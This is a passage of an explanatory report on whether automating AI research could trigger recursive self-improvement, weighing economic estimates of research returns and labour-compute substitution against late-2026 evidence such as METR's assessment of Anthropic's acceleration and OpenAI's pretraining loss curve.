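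These estimates extrapolate very far from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM results have to be extended across about five orders of magnitude in compute to reach 2023. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the estimated difference between the two architectures' trends was raised or lowered by a quarter, but the exact multipliers are uncertain. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found from historical data that improvements which grow with scale contributed very little.

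Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and their analysis stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. They cite a study that found most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though it claimed a tenfold gain for a new dataset. Data could account for some of the remaining gap, and for more of the progress since 2023.

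*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but offers another possible reason. Companies were buying more compute every year, so they may have looked for methods that would use it well. With a fixed number of chips, millions of automated researchers might find other kinds of improvement. But if better algorithms do need large training runs to be useful, a sudden jump in their quality would have a limited effect until companies had more compute.

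Automated searches screen ideas with small experiments, which can hide how much an idea would help at larger scale. A search on models of 20 million parameters, like ASI-ARCH's, would probably have noticed the Transformer, which already had a clear advantage at that size. But testing at one size could not have shown that the advantage would grow into the hundreds. The search would probably have missed the 2022 rule altogether, because the old and new rules give similar results in small runs.

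Searches could test each idea at several model sizes and rank ideas by how their advantage changes as models get larger. ASI-ARCH tested at three sizes, but it tested only the winners from the smallest size at the other two. Testing all 1,773 designs at larger sizes would have taken much more compute, which extra researchers don't provide.

### How to tell large advances from many small ones

Small improvements can still add up. A hundred independent 1% gains in training efficiency would together make training 2.7 times as efficient. If the gains overlapped as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, training would be a little under twice as efficient. An automated workforce might find hundreds of such gains in a year, but it would have to keep finding more to maintain the pace.

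ASI-ARCH's count of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues present as evidence that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. The count doesn't show how large each advance was, because every design only has to beat the same fixed standard. The size of the best discovery is more informative. Researchers could give 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same chips and the same time, then retest each group's best discovery on much larger models. If the best discovery hardly improved as the number of agents grew, extra labour would mainly be producing more small gains.

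They would also need to combine all the discoveries in one model, since separate gains may overlap, and tune the older methods as carefully as the new ones. An advantage that grew across several model sizes would be much stronger evidence of a large advance than a one-point lead at a single size.

It also matters who chose the problem. People told ASI-ARCH to improve linear attention and OPTScientist to improve optimisers, and both systems found better versions of each. The Transformer, by contrast, came from researchers who abandoned the standard design of their time. An automated researcher would come closer to that achievement if it rejected the design it was asked to improve and proposed a different one, which a company then chose for its next core training run.

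## What past data say about diminishing returns and compute

Nobody can yet measure the returns to research effort under full automation, so economists estimate them from years in which people did nearly all the research. Some compare growth in AI efficiency with growth in the research workforce to see whether r exceeds 1. Their central estimates are mostly above 1, with wide margins of error. Others study how AI companies divide their budgets between staff and chips to see whether labour can replace experimental compute. They reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

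### Estimating returns from two growth rates

In the standard growth model, technology improves at a steady rate when growth in research effort offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. r is then the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The best-known estimate for a whole economy comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew 1.41% a year while research effort grew 5.15% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), reports that Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32. At an r of 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by only 25%. Chan and colleagues describe the same pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken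 far more researchers.

If AI research had an r of 0.32, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon faded. But this US figure is weak evidence. Erdil and colleagues tested whether the number of researchers affected productivity, and they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. If it had none, the data would still show a link this strong about 13% of the time. Bloom and colleagues also derived research effort from spending, which includes equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower.

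### Estimates for AI and other software

Ho and Whitfill applied the growth model to AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Doubling research effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient if r is 1.2, and 3.7 times as efficient if r is 1.9.

Language models have the highest value, with a 90% interval of 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for computer vision (0.727 to 2.094) and reinforcement learning (0.380 to 2.708) include values above and below 1. Taken at face value, these results make an explosion quite plausible. Chan and colleagues use the λ and β from these results in their example of accelerating progress.

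Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, such as a threefold gain in training efficiency each year for language models, which is too little data to fit a curve. They instead used a Bayesian method from Erdil and colleagues, which starts with a very broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that would have produced the observed growth. In the 2024 paper, the starting range for r was 0.027 to 37.5, and a single observation narrowed it to 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision.

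The table gives Erdil and colleagues' results for several kinds of software. SAT solvers are programs that solve logic problems, and linear programming is a common way to find the best use of limited resources.

| Field | Simple ratio of growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
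| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the elaborate method gives almost the same answer as dividing one growth rate by the other. Computer chess is the only field in the table with detailed data over time, because developers of the open-source program Stockfish measure each improvement and record how many tests they run. The program's efficiency rose 55% a year and the number of tests rose 23% a year, a ratio of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth model to the full history, they got a lower estimate of r, 0.83.

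In chess, the one case with better data, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. If the estimate for language models were too high by the same factor, it would fall from 1.9 to about 0.65. Chess may be a poor guide to AI research, and effort there is measured in test runs rather than researchers' time. Still, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 paper, gives the chess result the most weight because its data are the best.

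The data are even less informative about λ, the effect of adding extra labour all at once. If researchers and efficiency both grow at steady rates, pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit equally well. In the US economy, researchers and efficiency rise together so closely that 67 years of data are about as informative about λ as three independent observations. Ho and Whitfill themselves call their λ of more than 1 unrealistic. The speed of progress in Chan and colleagues' example depends on that λ, so the speed is less well supported than the direction.

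### What a count of authors leaves out

AI companies don't publish how much research labour they have used over time, so Ho and Whitfill estimated it from publications. For language models, they searched the OpenAlex database for work tagged as both natural language processing and deep learning. Ho and Whitfill refer to the number of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. Using either count means assuming that research labour grew at the same rate as the count.

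The estimate of r is sensitive to how fast research labour grows. If training efficiency triples every year, r is 1.9 when research labour grows 1.8-fold a year, 1.2 when it grows 2.5-fold, and exactly 1 when it triples.

The count misses people whose work helped language models but was classified under another field. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by computer vision. If these neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the counted one, then total research labour grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher. On the other hand, publications are a poor measure of how many people train models inside companies, and that number has grown faster than the number of academic researchers.

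Counts of paper authors probably also leave out much of the work on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, suggests that most gains in training efficiency may come from better data. Companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion, do a lot of the data work, and few of their staff would appear in such counts.

The annual gain, which is the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. The threefold estimate for language models has a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Even with the number of authors held fixed, r could vary by a factor of ten across that interval. The essay's author thinks tenfold a year is a better guess, which would roughly double r in the simple ratio.

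### How rising compute can inflate the estimate

Experimental compute grew rapidly over the same years as the workforce. If researchers made progress partly because they could run more experiments, an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution. The largest training runs also grew, and some methods, like the Transformer, save far more compute at large scales. Measured efficiency could therefore rise simply because companies used existing methods in bigger runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute stopped growing, as it is assumed to do in a software-driven explosion.

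Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that includes compute, using OpenAI figures from late 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, and compute's share is higher if only research staff salaries are counted. With training efficiency growing threefold a year, this method gives an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow together.

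In a software-driven explosion, only labour would grow. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and can replace compute moderately well, the relevant return is a third of r. The estimate of 0.96 then falls to 0.32, the estimates from publications fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.212 to 1.07.

This correction may be too large, since a company's spending on compute is only an indirect measure of what the compute contributes. Forethought's forecast also allowed for compute, but its median was still 1.2 because other adjustments raised the figure. Much of the disagreement about r is therefore about how well labour can replace compute.

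Even if economists knew r exactly, they would also need to know how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. The growth model assumes that better software adds research labour in proportion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds almost no evidence on the size of this effect. It calculates that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to add about 15% to research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. Progress over the last two years suggests that a point adds less than that.

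### Two estimates of how well labour replaces compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI companies' choices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers and companies use much more of it per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. If companies hardly change the mix, they probably need both in fixed proportions.

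Their equation expresses this as:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ln is the natural logarithm. A σ below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of progress, as a negative ρ does in Davidson's formula, and a σ above 1 implies no ceiling.

The 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites.

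The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one report to work from, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. They took training compute from a list of published models, which leaves out a great deal. Their method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million over two years, but the company spent about $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. This error wouldn't change σ if it were the same size every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

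In the simpler model, researchers need compute of any kind, and the estimated σ is 2.58. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee. Labour and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, so a lack of chips would not stop an explosion.

The other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number they can run depends on research compute divided by the compute used in one of those runs. Chips became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. If labour could replace such experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards people. They spent more on compute instead, and the resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative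 values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

| Version of the analysis | σ if any compute will do | σ if experiments must be near-frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
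| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, but the simpler model's results are less stable. With the alternative compute prices, its σ falls to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 in Davidson's formula, which is within the range he considers most likely and implies a ceiling, though a high one.

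Neither model is clearly right. The simpler one has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't have changed σ. Yet doing so lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. The near-frontier model is estimated from data in which research compute is always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes, so the estimate can't show what companies would do if it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong.

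### Why a low elasticity would block an explosion

When σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three. When σ is below 1, the supply of experiments caps research effort, so even a high r cannot produce lasting acceleration.

In the near-frontier model, better algorithms would not raise that ceiling, because the company uses the compute they save to train a more capable AI system, and the company's experiments have to grow to match.

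As software kept improving, new ideas would get harder to find while research effort stayed at its ceiling. With the β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software quality would take twice as long as the last. If one doubling took 4.5 months, the next would take 9 and the one after 18. A smaller β would make the slowdown gentler but wouldn't prevent it. Progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case a fixed staff of human researchers could have started an explosion without automation, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

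A company could escape this limit if its largest training runs kept producing models of the same ability. Each gain in efficiency would then let it run more experiments at that level and more automated researchers. Both inputs would grow in proportion to software quality, so the condition for an explosion would again be an r above 1, whatever the elasticity. The company could build up an enormous workforce of automated researchers this way before it resumed training larger models.

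This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability keep revealing improvements that matter. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Automated researchers might get better at predicting which ideas will work at large scale.

### The objection from changing ratios

The history of AI offers a different test of how well labour and compute can replace each other. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and the number of people working on frontier AI by perhaps three or four. If neither input could replace the other, one of them should have become nearly worthless at some point, but companies have paid for both throughout.

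Suppose compute per researcher has risen 10,000-fold since 2012, ρ is −0.4, and labour and compute matter equally today. Davidson's formula then implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that 1% more labour would have raised the pace of progress by only 0.025%. If the two had mattered equally in 2012, extra compute would be almost useless now. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had come to matter equally just as economists began to study them. A low elasticity of substitution also implies that companies should spend a falling share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they have spent a rising share.

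This is strong evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in general. It is much weaker evidence against the near-frontier model. The largest training runs grew along with companies' total compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run may have stayed about the same over the decade, or fallen slightly. Frontier research labour has grown perhaps tenfold, after adjusting for duplicated work and differences in skill.

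A tenfold change is too small to reveal a hard limit. With ρ at −0.4 and the two inputs equally important at the start, 1% more labour would still raise the pace by about 0.28% after labour had grown tenfold. Experiments would be scarcer, but hiring researchers would still be worthwhile. The model can also explain why companies spend so much on compute, since they need more each year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

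A limit that takes hold just above today's level of labour is still odd. A company with OpenAI's chips but employees who thought a tenth as fast as OpenAI's would surely make much slower progress, so it would be surprising if employees who thought ten times as fast made hardly any difference. A defender of the near-frontier model can reply that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more. Those requests show that compute is scarce today, but not how much more researchers could learn from the same compute by designing better experiments.

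### Experiments that could settle it

More data of the same kind would help only a little, because labour, compute and software quality have grown together. Companies also hire people and buy chips where they expect progress, so a strong link between spending and results doesn't prove that the spending caused the results. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. If groups with few chips did nearly as well, compute would be a weaker constraint than the near-frontier model implies. They also suggest testing methods at many scales to see how often an improvement found in small training runs survives in large ones. A third project would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms by varying each independently. If most progress came from data,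 they would think an explosion less likely, though they accept that AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity, but no trial with randomly assigned compute budgets seems to have been published by late 2026. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that more data were still needed to settle the question. In October, Tadepalli cited Whitfill and Wu for a range from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli's own model uses an elasticity of 0.61, in line with earlier growth models, which drew on estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy.

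The closest work so far is a set of small scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI describes the project as short of compute and says that larger versions still need to be done, as do studies of post-training and of researchers with few chips. The Epoch AI writer leans towards thinking that limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, but calls the evidence shaky.

Automated researchers make a randomised trial much more practical. A company could give identical copies of an agent the same research problem and vary the number of copies separately from the number of chips. It would have to vary labour by a factor of a hundred or more, because Davidson's formula predicts only small differences at ten times the labour, and ordinary variation between projects could hide them. The company would then need to retest the discoveries in much larger training runs, because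 Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether small experiments are enough. Only a few companies have the chips for those runs.

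## How much AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

No company has published such a trial, but by late 2026 there was better evidence than growth rates from years when people did nearly all the research. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss, which has fallen much faster since early 2026. People disagree about how much of the speedup was due to AI, because both companies made other changes around the same time.

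These comparisons use an acceleration factor, which is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. The factor depends heavily on which earlier period is chosen, because an unusually slow one makes later progress look fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave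 it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a main estimate of around 2 for the acceleration factor on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph on the forum LessWrong and put the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier slope about 15.

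The 95% interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. When METR tried other reasonable ways, the factor ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

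The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who saw only the public models could make that argument. Progress could have both jumped and continued at a faster rate. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times in a version that gave researchers ten weeks to start benefiting from the new model. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

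Benchmark scores may also rise faster than usefulness in research. Anthropic's models now score close to full marks on a growing number of the tests, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect ability on tasks without clear answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Anthropic's experience is similar, its models may be improving at real research tasks by less than a factor of 2 would suggest.

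### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow its research down.

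Readers therefore have to trust METR on some important points. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the dispute about experimental compute, but outsiders cannot examine the analysis behind it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

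Some features of the arrangement could have influenced METR. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also says criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

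Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

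METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025.

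AI could have this effect without working autonomously. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". As dprkay points out, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them called it the biggest cause. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

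### Late reinforcement learning at Anthropic

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation that can be checked against public scores. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed no such change then. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the ordinary index without any internal models.

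If these were two separate accelerations, one from reinforcement learning and one from automated research, the leading company should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once. This leads nostalgebraist to suspect that Anthropic's acceleration also came from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough.

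Epoch AI's study of the first acceleration gives some support to this idea. The acceleration coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. It appeared in three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was an index based on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task, which may explain why progress on it did not speed up.

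nostalgebraist's account would also help to explain why METR's factor falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so much of it comes after OpenAI sped up. Adding OpenAI's models makes the earlier period look faster and the recent change look smaller.

This explanation could still be right even if METR is correct about training compute, because a company can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making its total compute grow faster. But METR saw Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training, so it could judge this better than outsiders. METR thinks non-AI factors influenced the late-2025 acceleration, so nostalgebraist could be partly right.

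The two explanations lead to different predictions. If late reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly their new rate, even as Claude does more of the research, and progress on tasks that reinforcement learning neglects should have changed little. If automated research is the main cause, their rise should keep accelerating as the models improve, and other companies that rely heavily on agents should speed up too. Tests like the one that Epoch AI found to be an exception would be especially useful for distinguishing the two, because automated researchers should eventually speed up progress on neglected tasks as well.

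### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

nostalgebraist's explanation cannot account for a sudden improvement in pretraining loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

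This bend is more striking than it may look, because loss usually gets harder to reduce as it falls. A company that steadily enlarged its training runs without changing its methods would expect its curve to flatten.

But the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 was the main exception. OpenAI's models became far more capable over those years, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. Loss began to improve steadily again with GPT-5.3.

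gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the bend mostly reflects delayed work. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then ran several larger training runs in quick succession on chips it had not been able to use well before. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

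A rough calculation with METR's slopes shows how much a delay in releasing improvements could matter. Loss fell by 0.022 a year for two years and then at a rate of 0.156 a year for six months, a total of about 0.12. If OpenAI had released the same improvements evenly over those two and a half years, its loss would have fallen by about 0.05 a year, and there would have been no bend.

If gw is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, probably within a few model releases. The loss would then fall at a rate closer to 0.05 than to 0.156. If automated researchers are responsible, the loss should keep falling at least as fast as it has since February, even after the backlog is gone. Both could be true, since OpenAI's agents were also doing much more research by the summer. But the faster fall began in February, and before June the agents had run for fewer total hours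 than people worked. That timing favours gw's explanation for the start of the rapid fall, though AI could have contributed more later.

The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even when a model has improved. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change in 2024 could make progress in the earlier years look slower than it was, but it could not create a bend in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test text is small.

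Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, which also falls over time. The two companies use different tokenisers and training data, so comparing their numbers directly would be misleading. Any company's loss would fall as it trained larger models on more text, so a fall alone is not evidence that research has sped up.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

General capability scores don't show the speed-up one might expect if OpenAI's pretraining really began improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, MCI, shows the break in trend seen in the loss data.

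This is partly because capability scores include everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company can therefore improve its models quickly while pretraining loss barely changes, as OpenAI did before 2026.

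The opposite case, where loss improves faster but capability scores stay on trend, is harder to explain. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, whereas many capability tests let it write a long chain of thought first. A new model might be much better before any reasoning but gain less from each extra page of it, so its advantage would be larger in the loss data than in the test results. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research.

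The tests may also be part of the problem. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. When models can do almost everything on a test, a much better model scores only slightly higher.

Whatever the cause, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence about the speed of research as a whole, because it covers one part of training at one company and compares it with a period when that part was making almost no progress.

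### How more code becomes more progress

The most dramatic figures from inside AI companies are about code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research an individual could do with eight times the code. His simplest model is

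researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The rest of the job, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues, holds back the gain.

This model assumes that code can replace other work moderately well. Kwa also tried assuming that it is a better or worse substitute, and found that the answer hardly changed:

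| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same output. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold.

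AI probably helps more with simple code than with code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which is the middle of that range, the eightfold increase in lines is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold increase, and researchers produce only about twice as much as before.

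Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Code that passes its tests may also be poor. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark.

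Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. The true figure could be higher if AI also helps with other work, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The overall pace of progress rises by less, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

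If compute stays the same, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. Eight times the code therefore corresponds to perhaps 2.5 times the research per person and 1.7 times the progress.

This is close to what METR's later judgement implies. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times its earlier level, it contributed a factor of about 1.7. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate starts from lines of code and the other from benchmark scores. But both depend on guesses, and a small change in either β or the 80% would end the agreement.

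A more direct method is to time people on similar tasks with and without AI. METR's early-2025 trial did this and found that experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This makes it hard to rely on surveys, such as one from March 2026 in which Anthropic employees reported a median fourfold gain in output.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not measure time accurately for developers who ran several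 agents at once.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Research can become twice as fast and then stay at that speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, gives a condition for acceleration to continue without more staff or chips. METR first described the work in July 2026. The model follows a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

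return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term measures how strongly one step of the loop affects the next. The first term, r, is the returns to research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that training efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r equals 1. They set the last term to 6.5, which means that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

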